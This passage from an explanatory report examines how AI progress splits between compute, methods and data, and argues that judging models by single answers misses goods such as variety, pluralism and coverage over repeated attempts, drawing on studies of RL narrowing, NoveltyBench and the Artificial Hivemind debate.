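The total of 3,360 is uncertain. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate extends the LSTM curve more than 100,000-fold. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than tuning transformers, and better-tuned LSTMs could narrow the gap. The direct comparisons are stronger evidence for a growing transformer advantage than for the 352-fold figure.

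*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show why methods that help more at larger scales make it hard to divide progress between compute and algorithms. Compared with an older design, a mixture-of-experts design might multiply effective compute by 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by 4 at 10²⁵. If a laboratory adopts the new design at 10²⁰ operations and then changes only the size of its training runs, by 10²⁵ its training compute has grown 100,000-fold but its effective compute has grown about 364,000-fold. The extra factor of 3.6 would count as algorithmic progress, even though the laboratory discovered nothing new as it scaled up. The gain required both the design and the extra compute, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

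The measured rate also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twofold when measured against ordinary transformers.

Davidson thinks this problem is small when a company measures progress over short periods. Suppose its 2025 model takes 10²⁵ operations to train and its 2026 model takes 3 × 10²⁵, and the 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ to match the newer model. The apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company can train a model with the 2026 methods using only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. Davidson invented these figures too, and has asked companies to publish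 the real ones, which would show how much progress could continue without larger training runs.

### Better text as a method

Some of the gain that researchers attribute to algorithms comes from better training text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that most of the gain does. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered, often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well.

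Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with different combinations of recipes and text collections published between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. At 10¹⁹ training operations, the newer text raised efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes raised it 3.7-fold. The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, about half the common estimate.

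The balance may be different for leading models, because small models have little capacity and benefit more from careful filtering than large ones do. Patel and Han also argue that efficiency is the wrong measure of what the newer recipes achieved, because many of the changes kept training stable or saved memory. Those changes let developers use far more compute than the older recipes could have handled.

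Gains from better text can also depend on compute that isn't counted. In distillation, a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the compute, but the 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT. Ho and colleagues (2025) therefore excluded distilled models from their estimate.

### Anthropic's training runs

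In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model abilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some of these had advanced the frontier. That count includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude.

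Vladimir Nesov cautioned in a reply to that post that "most" may not include Anthropic's largest models, which could have used more compute. So it would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with about a tenth of the compute estimated for that model.

A rough calculation is consistent with Kaplan's claim. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Ord's figures, so a Claude model under the limit used at most five times as much. With the average slope that Ho and colleagues (2025) measured, five times the compute adds 0.27 points of ability. GPT-5 scored 1.05 points above GPT-4 on the same scale, and a model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must be further ahead. Extra training compute would therefore explain at most about a quarter of the improvement since GPT-4. Part of the rest comes from longer reasoning at inference, which uses compute that is not counted in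 training totals.

### Why research still needs compute

Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to ifeng.com, this is because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations.

These claims are compatible because a model's training compute normally includes only the computation that went into that model, not the failed trials and comparisons between recipes from which the laboratory learned how to train it. Josh You's estimate for a run of 10²⁷ operations, scaled down tenfold, implies that a run of 10²⁶ would take three months on about 4% of the GPUs OpenAI had at the time. A laboratory can keep its final runs modest while its total compute grows quickly, as Anthropic's has.

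Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes progress in methods as a process of trying ideas and seeing which ones work. People or AI systems supply the ideas and the code, and chips run the tests. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Under this formula, doubling only the research compute makes progress 37% faster, and quadrupling it makes progress 87% faster. The exponents are assumptions, but the formula shows how spending on chips can later lead to better methods.

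The split between compute and methods also affects how much credit AI deserves for speeding up research. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers would buy more compute for them, and that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share to less than half. The lower figure depends on Anthropic having increased its research compute in step with its researchers' output, which Tadepalli infers from the company's incentives.

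### Whether laboratories are still scaling

If "scaling" means training similar models with more and more compute, it poorly describes most Claude releases in 2026. It describes OpenAI's releases better, since Astra took a far larger training run than GPT-4, but OpenAI has improved its methods too. Cotra and Denain measured a faster fall in the loss of OpenAI's models. Their measurement alone does not show whether larger runs or better methods caused it.

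"Scaling" still describes both companies if it means increasing all the compute that goes into building AI. That includes compute for experiments and synthetic data, so better methods come partly from scaling. This broader meaning fits the spending better and is close to what Sutton recommended.

The two meanings lead to different expectations about what happens if the supply of chips stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, because the largest gains need larger runs and may not show up in small trials. Davidson expects a much smaller effect. Regulators face a related choice about how much to rely on compute. California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for its rules on frontier models, and most of the 2026 Claude models fall below it. McCandlish wants to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ and also consider what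 models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

The broader kind of scaling is also harder to forecast. The 2020 and 2022 laws apply to fixed training methods, and researchers have no equally well-tested law for how much those methods would improve if a laboratory doubled its research compute.

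## The argument that better single answers are an incomplete goal

Whether a laboratory relies on larger training runs or better methods, it mostly measures progress by how well a model does one task at a time. Several researchers argue that this leaves out part of what people want from AI. None of them makes the whole argument, so the version here is a reconstruction from their work:

1. Laboratories train and test models mainly for single-answer quality, which is how good one response to one prompt is when judged alone.
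2. Some of what people want is not a property of any one answer. Examples are a range of options, differences between what different people receive, a fit with differing values, and help that builds up over time.
3. Better single answers do not reliably supply these things.

If the premises are true, improving single answers is an incomplete goal. It could still be the most important one, since a wide range of bad answers is of little use.

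The closest published version of this argument is *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), by the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo. They argue that laboratories compete to build one powerful model, and that benchmarks reinforce this by ranking individual models. A high rank brings press coverage, investment and customers. But their subject is scientific discovery, and they compare one model with many models rather than one answer with many answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) is closer to the second premise because it argues that, for some tasks, evaluation should cover the quality and variety of a whole set of answers.

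The first premise is true provided it keeps the qualifier "mainly". RL usually rewards correct attempts, and most benchmarks count correct answers. Newer tests give a model hours of work, which is closer to real use, but they still grade one result at a time.

### Goods that no single answer has

Suppose a thousand people ask a model to name their new bakery, and it gives them all the same excellent name. Each answer is good on its own, but the result is bad for everyone who wanted a distinctive name. Shared mistakes cause a more serious version of this problem. Suppose 100 banks use models that each have a 1% chance of missing a certain risk, so that on average one bank will miss it. If the models are independent, usually no more than a few banks will miss it at once. If all the banks use one model that always gives the same answer, the average accuracy is the same, but there is a 1% chance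 that all 100 will fail together. Singer and Garzino Demo give the 2008 financial crisis as an example, because nearly all the major economic models shared the same assumptions and missed it.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) argues that the value of variety depends on whether the aim is factual accuracy, usefulness to a user, fair representation of society or safety. A patient who asks for the correct dose of a medicine, for example, wants one answer. The second premise therefore applies only to some tasks.

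Cost, access and safety are also good reasons to look beyond the quality of single answers, but they would matter even if every question had exactly one good answer. A laboratory can make the same answer cheaper or offer it to more people without changing its content. For example, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the company is giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. Safety depends partly on rare failures, which Zhao notes can be catastrophic even while average performance improves smoothly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the broader point that scaling laws predict technical measures rather than value to users. It cites GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although the model had improved as the laws predicted.

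### Loss does not favor one answer

Pretraining loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the full range of text that people write, as in the earlier example of "tea" and "coffee". If six in ten people answer a question with "city" and four in ten with "countryside", the best predictor reproduces that 60–40 split. The lower loss that scaling laws predict therefore does not by itself explain why a model keeps giving the same answer.

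RL can push the model toward a single answer. Suppose the reward for each answer is the share of people who prefer it, 0.6 for "city" and 0.4 for "countryside". If the model answers "city" with a probability of q, the average reward is

reward = 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This increases with q up to q = 1, so the best policy is to always answer "city". Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the base model, which preserves some variety. In the standard version with a penalty weight of β, the odds of "city" become 1.5 × e^(0.2/β). With β = 0.1, the probability of "city" rises from 60% to 92%.

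Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, found this narrowing in real models. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions with those of people in several countries. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance between each model's answers and those of Americans. A distance of zero means the model gave each answer in the same proportion as Americans did.

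| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Post-training moved every model in the table further from the human answers. On a personality test, GPT-3 moved closer, but Sorensen and colleagues were unsure whether the two versions they compared were the same model before and after post-training. American and Japanese respondents were only 0.26 apart, and even the base models were all further than that from the Americans. A model with a low loss on web text imitates the people who wrote that text, who may differ from the people who answer surveys.

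Base models are also worse at answering questions. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that the base version of Llama-3-8B gave more varied but lower-quality answers than the post-trained version. Laboratories therefore have a good reason for post-training, even though it is the main reason models tend toward one answer. Singer and Garzino Demo are right that the scaling laws encouraged laboratories to concentrate on single models, but the pretraining laws do not favor single answers. The RL curves of Khatri and colleagues come closer to favoring them, because they track the share of attempts that are correct.

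### A model that repeats itself

Testing one answer per problem can lead to choosing the wrong model. For example, suppose Model A always gives the same answer to a problem and is right on 60% of problems. Model B has a 50% chance of being right on each attempt at any problem, and its attempts are independent. A checker recognizes any right answer. With k attempts, Model B fails only if all of them are wrong, so on average it solves 1 − 0.5^k of the problems.

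| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 60% | 88% |
| 5 | 60% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.9% |

Model A ranks first on a test that allows one attempt, but a user who can check five attempts should choose Model B. The size of Model B's advantage depends on generous assumptions, and Zhao warns that attempts may be correlated and checkers unreliable. The next table shows Model B's results for up to five attempts, with one assumption changed at a time.

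| Assumption | Problems solved by Model B |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts and a perfect checker | 97% |
| The checker also accepts one wrong answer in five, and the user takes the first accepted answer | 82% |
| Model B has a 90% chance on half the problems and a 10% chance on the others | 70% |
| There is no checker, and the user picks one of the answers at random | 50% |

Model A is the better choice again if there is no checker. Model B cannot exceed 83% with the faulty checker, however many attempts it makes. Five attempts also use about five times as much compute as one, so a fair comparison would give Model A the same compute for longer reasoning.

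The example supports the third premise, because a developer who replaced Model B with Model A would improve single answers but make the best of five worse. But it gives little reason to value variety for its own sake, because the user needs only one right answer and Model B's right answers could all be identical.

### Diverse groups and able individuals

Hong and Page (2004) make a well-known theoretical argument for diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They use "diversity" to mean different ways of approaching a problem, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004) explains. Their main evidence is a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*.

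The simulated problem is a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Higher points represent better solutions. Each problem solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the list 4, 12, 5 first looks 4 points ahead and moves there if that point is higher. It then does the same with 12 and 5, and repeats the list until none of the three steps leads higher. In a group, each solver continues from where the last one stopped, until no solver can find a higher point.

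Grim and colleagues compared the nine solvers with the best individual scores to nine chosen at random. Across 1,000 random circles, the best solvers reached an average height of 92.53 and the random ones 94.82. The random group won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers did worse as a group because they were too similar. On one circle, all nine had both 4 and 12 in their lists, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

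Hong and Page also offered a theorem. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) called it trivial once its errors were corrected. The theorem assumes that no solver always succeeds alone, that all the different solvers together always succeed, and that many copies of one solver do no better than one. A large enough random group will almost certainly include every kind of solver and therefore succeed. A group of the best individual performers, chosen from a far larger pool with many copies of each solver, will consist entirely of copies of the single best one, which sometimes fails. The random group's advantage thus follows almost directly from the assumptions. Thompson also pointed out that an employer cannot hire fifty copies of the same applicant.

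Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. In a version with numbers up to 20, groups whose lists differed as much as possible did worse than the median random group. Grim and colleagues reply that other diverse groups regularly beat random ones. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, Singer (2019) also defends the original interpretation and calls for clearer ways to measure diversity. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn (2017) rejects most of Thompson's criticisms but accepts that the point about randomness is valuable.

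Grim and colleagues found a more important limit. When heights are random, a solver that does well on one circle does no better than others on the next, so the "best" solvers are merely lucky. When the team made neighboring points similar in height, skill carried over from one problem to another, and groups of experts usually beat more diverse groups. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes from its own replication that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models cannot reliably show when. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that ability wins under more realistic assumptions, such as a pool of solvers with no copies.

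The objection about copies is weaker for AI than for people, since a company can run thousands of copies of one model. Thompson's own example, in which ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house all paint the same wall, matches how Model A behaves. But the finding about skill supports the laboratories, because a strong language model does well on many kinds of problem and so resembles the experts in the modified simulation more than the lucky solvers in the original. Singer and Garzino Demo cite Hong and Page as proof that diverse groups can be expected to beat experts on hard problems, which is a stronger claim than what Singer and the other researchers found in 2019.

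There may also be an economic case for variety. *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026) argues that varied systems outperform uniform ones when resources are limited, but that the advantage disappears when resources are infinite. On this view, more scale could eventually do what variety does, but it would take more resources.

### Searching for novelty

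Computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) that aiming directly at a goal can prevent a program from reaching it. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. One version of the program kept the networks whose robots ended closest to the exit. The other ignored the exit and kept those whose robots ended far from where earlier robots had stopped. In a hard maze, the first version succeeded in 3 of 40 runs and the second in 39. The first got stuck in dead ends near the exit, while the second eventually found a way around them. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman extended the argument to science and invention, where the steps that lead to a discovery often do not resemble it.

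If they are right, training that rewards only the best current answer could remove ideas that would have been useful later. But the maze was small and enclosed, so a robot that kept visiting new places would soon reach most of them. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, the search for novelty mostly failed too. The space of possible texts is far larger than a maze, and most novel texts are worthless. Training a language model therefore requires a standard of quality as well as a reward for novelty.

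### Three kinds of pluralism

People also disagree about what makes an answer good. Sorensen and colleagues point out that training on average preferences treats this disagreement as noise. They define three ways a model could reflect a variety of values.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Where one would look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers to a question | In one long answer or a set of answers |
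| Steerable | Faithfully adopts a perspective that the user or developer specifies | In answers to the same question under different instructions |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | In many answers to the same question |

The first kind is named after the Overton window, the range of political views that the public considers acceptable. A single answer can be fully pluralistic in this sense. The other two kinds are the clearest support for the second premise, because nobody can tell from one answer whether a model has either one.

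An accuracy test can miss differences in values even when it covers many answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) measured how well models followed the decision processes of different organizations. In one area, models that followed those processes to very different degrees made similarly accurate decisions, so scoring only the decisions would not have shown which organization's values a model was applying.

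Each kind of pluralism can also do harm. Someone must decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad choice can give a fringe view as much space as a well-supported one. A model that adopts a group's perspective may reduce the group to a stereotype. One that copies a population's views will repeat harmful views in proportion to how common they are. Sorensen and colleagues accept that some uses, such as customer support, may need a model that behaves predictably. A single model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions of pluralism at once, so developers would still have to choose what a product is for.

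### Questions with one right answer

The best argument for pursuing better single answers comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. Complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, accompanied 42%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs, and 14 others needed repairs.

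*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech and colleagues estimate the average compute at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how evenly the prime numbers are spread, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. That proof took more than OpenAI's standard procedure. Another paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions.

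One correct proof of such a theorem is very valuable, and a second adds much less. The results also count against Singer and Garzino Demo's expectation that deep breakthroughs will come from diverse groups of AI agents rather than from single agents. Leech and colleagues say at least three of the results are at the level of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

The argument still holds, because it requires only that *some* goods lie outside single answers. The mathematical results show how much a laboratory can still gain by improving single answers, which affects how much weight the missing goods deserve. The success rate also matters. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made publishable progress on about 9% and fully solved about 6%. OpenAI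 could pick out the successes, but a mathematician who cared about only one of those problems would probably have got no publishable result.

Much of an answer's value also depends on what happens after it is given. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expected some uses to follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". A proof can be correct and still be hard to understand, and a model that explains its proof over many conversations would provide help in understanding it that the proof alone does not.

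### Several options from one model

A model can often offer several options in one reply. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites the view that ordinary post-training is compatible with Overton pluralism, because longer replies usually include a few different perspectives. This is a good answer to the complaint that users see too few options. A careful evaluator would count a useful list toward the quality of a single answer, so this part of the second premise depends partly on how quality is defined.

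If all thousand bakers get the same list of five names, many of them will still choose the same one. Lists also don't work when a model has to act, since it can send only one version of an email. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people's preference for confident answers may make models less likely to present several views.

Users can also ask for variety directly. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared independent attempts with two other methods: having the model write several answers in a single pass, and having it write them one at a time with the earlier ones in view. With the same budget, both methods gave more varied answers of similar quality. A narrow set of independent answers therefore doesn't prove that the model can't give more varied ones.

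This weakens the third premise, since a more able model may be better at following such a request. But the user has to know that the first answer was only one of many, and different people who each ask for variety may still receive similar sets of answers. Singer and Garzino Demo add that a model told to criticize itself will usually have the same gaps in knowledge that caused its mistake. If its training data lacks a certain chemical interaction, every role it plays will probably miss that interaction. They prefer teams of models with different designs and training data, but accept that assigning different perspectives to copies of one model brings some of the benefits. Their disagreement with their critics is therefore about how much this method can achieve.

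### Training for what is missing

A laboratory that values variety can measure it and train for it. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* proposes a score that adds up the quality of all the different answers in a set and divides the total by the highest total possible for a set of that size. Suppose the best possible set contains five different perfect answers, each worth 1. Five copies of one perfect answer would score 20%, while five different answers worth 0.8 each would score 80%. A laboratory using this score would choose a different model from one that looked only at the best answer.

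*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) applied the idea in Darling, a method that adds a reward for differences in meaning to the usual RL reward for quality. On five tests of creative writing and instruction following, Darling produced better and more original answers than RL for quality alone. In competition mathematics, it raised the share of problems solved on a single attempt and the share solved in at least one of several attempts. The extra variety seems to have helped the models find better answers during training. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) also trained one small model to present several defensible views, without a separate model for each community.

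These results undermine the idea that developers must choose between quality and variety. They also support the argument's conclusion, because the models improved when researchers trained them for more than the quality of single answers. A laboratory that accepts the argument can therefore keep its data centers and most of its methods, and change what it rewards its models for during training.

Some of the missing benefits are harder to turn into a reward. Darling compares answers to the same prompt, which a developer can collect during training. Measuring how similar answers are across a whole society would require data from competing companies. Even with that data, no single company would have a strong reason to give slightly worse answers so that the public receives more variety.

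## Many attempts and different answers

Measurements can settle part of the dispute over single answers. Researchers have measured how often a model succeeds on a later attempt after failing on earlier ones, and how much its answers to the same open question differ. Repeated attempts matter most in mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong. For open requests, such as naming a bakery, they help only if the answers differ in substance.

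### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that are right, which is what people usually mean by accuracy. Pass@k, or coverage, is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at each problem and see whether any succeeds, but this gives noisy results. Researchers instead make a larger number of attempts, N, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include a correct one:

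pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the N − c wrong attempts) / (ways to choose k of all N attempts)

The reported score is the average over all problems. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem and two are right. Of the 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, 56 contain only wrong ones, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Estimates are too low on average if they treat the observed success rate, here 20%, as the model's exact chance of success. That method gives 1 − 0.8³, or 49%.

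### Thousands of attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage with up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem.

| Model | Task | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests, programming contest problems | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH, competition mathematics | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
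| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite, real faults in open-source software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |

By trying repeatedly, a weaker model overtook the best system of the time, which solved 43% of the SWE-bench Lite problems in one attempt. Repeated attempts could also be cheaper. Five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the set for about $11, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But the Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. The MATH result for the smallest models may also include many lucky guesses, because the test scores only the final answer.

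Coverage roughly followed a formula:

c ≈ e^(a × k^b)

Here c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative constants. As k grows, k^b shrinks toward zero and coverage approaches 100%. Fitting the constants to the first and last SWE-bench Lite results gives a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. The curve then predicts 27% coverage for five attempts, close to the measured 29.6%, and 70% for 2,500 attempts. Brown and colleagues found the formula less exact than the scaling laws for training, and it fitted some results on formal proofs poorly.

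High coverage is useful only if someone can find the right answer among the wrong ones. Tests can check computer code and a proof checker can check a formal proof, but no such tool exists for mathematical word problems. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. The team also picked one answer per problem by majority vote, by the score of a separate reward model, or by a combination of the two. With the method that gained most from the extra attempts, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

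A majority vote will not select an answer that appears in one attempt out of a hundred. A better judge might, because the reasoning behind correct answers was usually sound. The team read 105 examples from a simpler set of word problems and found valid reasoning in more than 90%. Automatic tests also make mistakes. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, they rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

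The scores are now mainly of historical interest. The MATH score of Olmo 3.1 Think is close to the coverage that Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached only with thousands of attempts, although Olmo is four times larger and the two teams used different selections of problems. Developers now also use repeated attempts to train models, through reinforcement learning. Something must still check the answers, which is one reason the Lean proofs that accompany many of OpenAI's mathematical results are useful. *PRISM* (2026) reports that models often repeat the same approach to a problem, so further attempts add less than they could.

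### What reinforcement learning does to coverage

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues asked whether RL enables a model to solve new problems or only makes it succeed more often on problems it could already solve. They compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

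Accuracy can rise while coverage falls. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 10%, and with 100 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If RL raises its chance to 90% on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@100 falls to 50%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in a real model. After RL, it solved more problems nearly every time, but there were also more problems it never solved. In one of their training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

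Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance. The team also read the reasoning behind rare correct answers in mathematics. For 25 of the hardest solvable problems in one set, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24, and the RL version to 23.

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had only made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce. A model trained instead on a stronger model's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given.

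The finding is solid for these models but weaker evidence about RL in general. The team's own training runs used only 2,000 problems. Increasing the attempts per problem from 8 to 32 during training improved pass@k slightly, and the team left open whether much longer RL could overtake the base model.

The claim that a base model can already produce a solution also means less on long tasks. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and RL raises the chance of getting each one right from 50% to 90%. The chance of completing the proof rises from about one in a million to 12%. The base model could still produce the proof, but it would take about a million attempts. Yue and colleagues tested relatively short problems, for which a few hundred attempts were often enough.

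Other researchers argue that different training can avoid the narrowing. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for using a curriculum, or a chosen order of training problems, instead of mixing them at random. Darling's reward for variety raised both pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics. *PRISM* lists other methods that reward rare outcomes or encourage exploration. The loss of coverage therefore seems to result from rewarding only correctness, which developers can change, rather than being an unavoidable effect of RL.

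### How alike the answers are

Coverage cannot measure variety when a question has no single right answer. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts that should produce a range of answers. Of these prompts, 1,000 came from real conversations with ChatGPT. The study drew ten answers per prompt from each model and counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with new character names but the same plot did not count as different.

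A small model trained on human judgments made these comparisons. The paper gives the model's agreement with people as 79% in one place and 71% in another.

The benchmark also has a usefulness score, which gives repeated answers no value and assumes that the user has an 80% chance of asking for another answer after each one. Ten copies of a perfect answer would score 2.24 out of 10.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Usefulness out of 10 |
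|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.65 | 3.11 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.94 | 2.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same family. However, GPT-4o's answers were slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini's, and the largest Llama's were more varied than those of the 70-billion-parameter model. Variety alone is a poor guide to quality. The smallest Llama gave the most distinct answers, but their weakness made it much less useful than the 8-billion-parameter model. The models may also differ in their post-training, so the table does not isolate the effect of size.

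Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts themselves, and their answers varied more than those of most of the models, even though they all came from one institution. The eight researchers each named a different car as the best to buy in 2023, while five sample answers from GPT-4o all named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. Some users may want a consistent recommendation, but a simulated die should not keep landing on similar numbers.

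In the team's survey of conference papers, more than 90% of the 67 that introduced benchmarks in 2024 and 2025 judged models by a single answer, which suggests why developers might overlook the problem.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

Different models can also give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of more than 70 models, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were. Identical answers score 1 on this scale, and answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2.

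Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to describe an iPhone case, and two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page. Jiang and colleagues warn that a team of different models may therefore be less varied than it seems, which is a problem for Singer and Garzino Demo's proposal to rely on such teams.

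In the best-known example, the researchers asked for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional chart, the answers formed two main groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in only 13.6%, while the rest included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. They also re-examined part of the original data, where the figures were 90.2% for rivers and 3.3% for weaving. They therefore rejected the description of two clusters in favor of one dominant metaphor with many rare alternatives, which still means that most answers used the same metaphor.

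Their criticism of the similarity scores matters more. Two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format, so they score far higher than answers to unrelated requests even if their ideas differ. A river metaphor and a thief metaphor, for example, can easily score 0.7. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8, while 61% of all pairs did in one of the original tests. The models do repeat themselves, but by this standard much less than the original comparison suggests.

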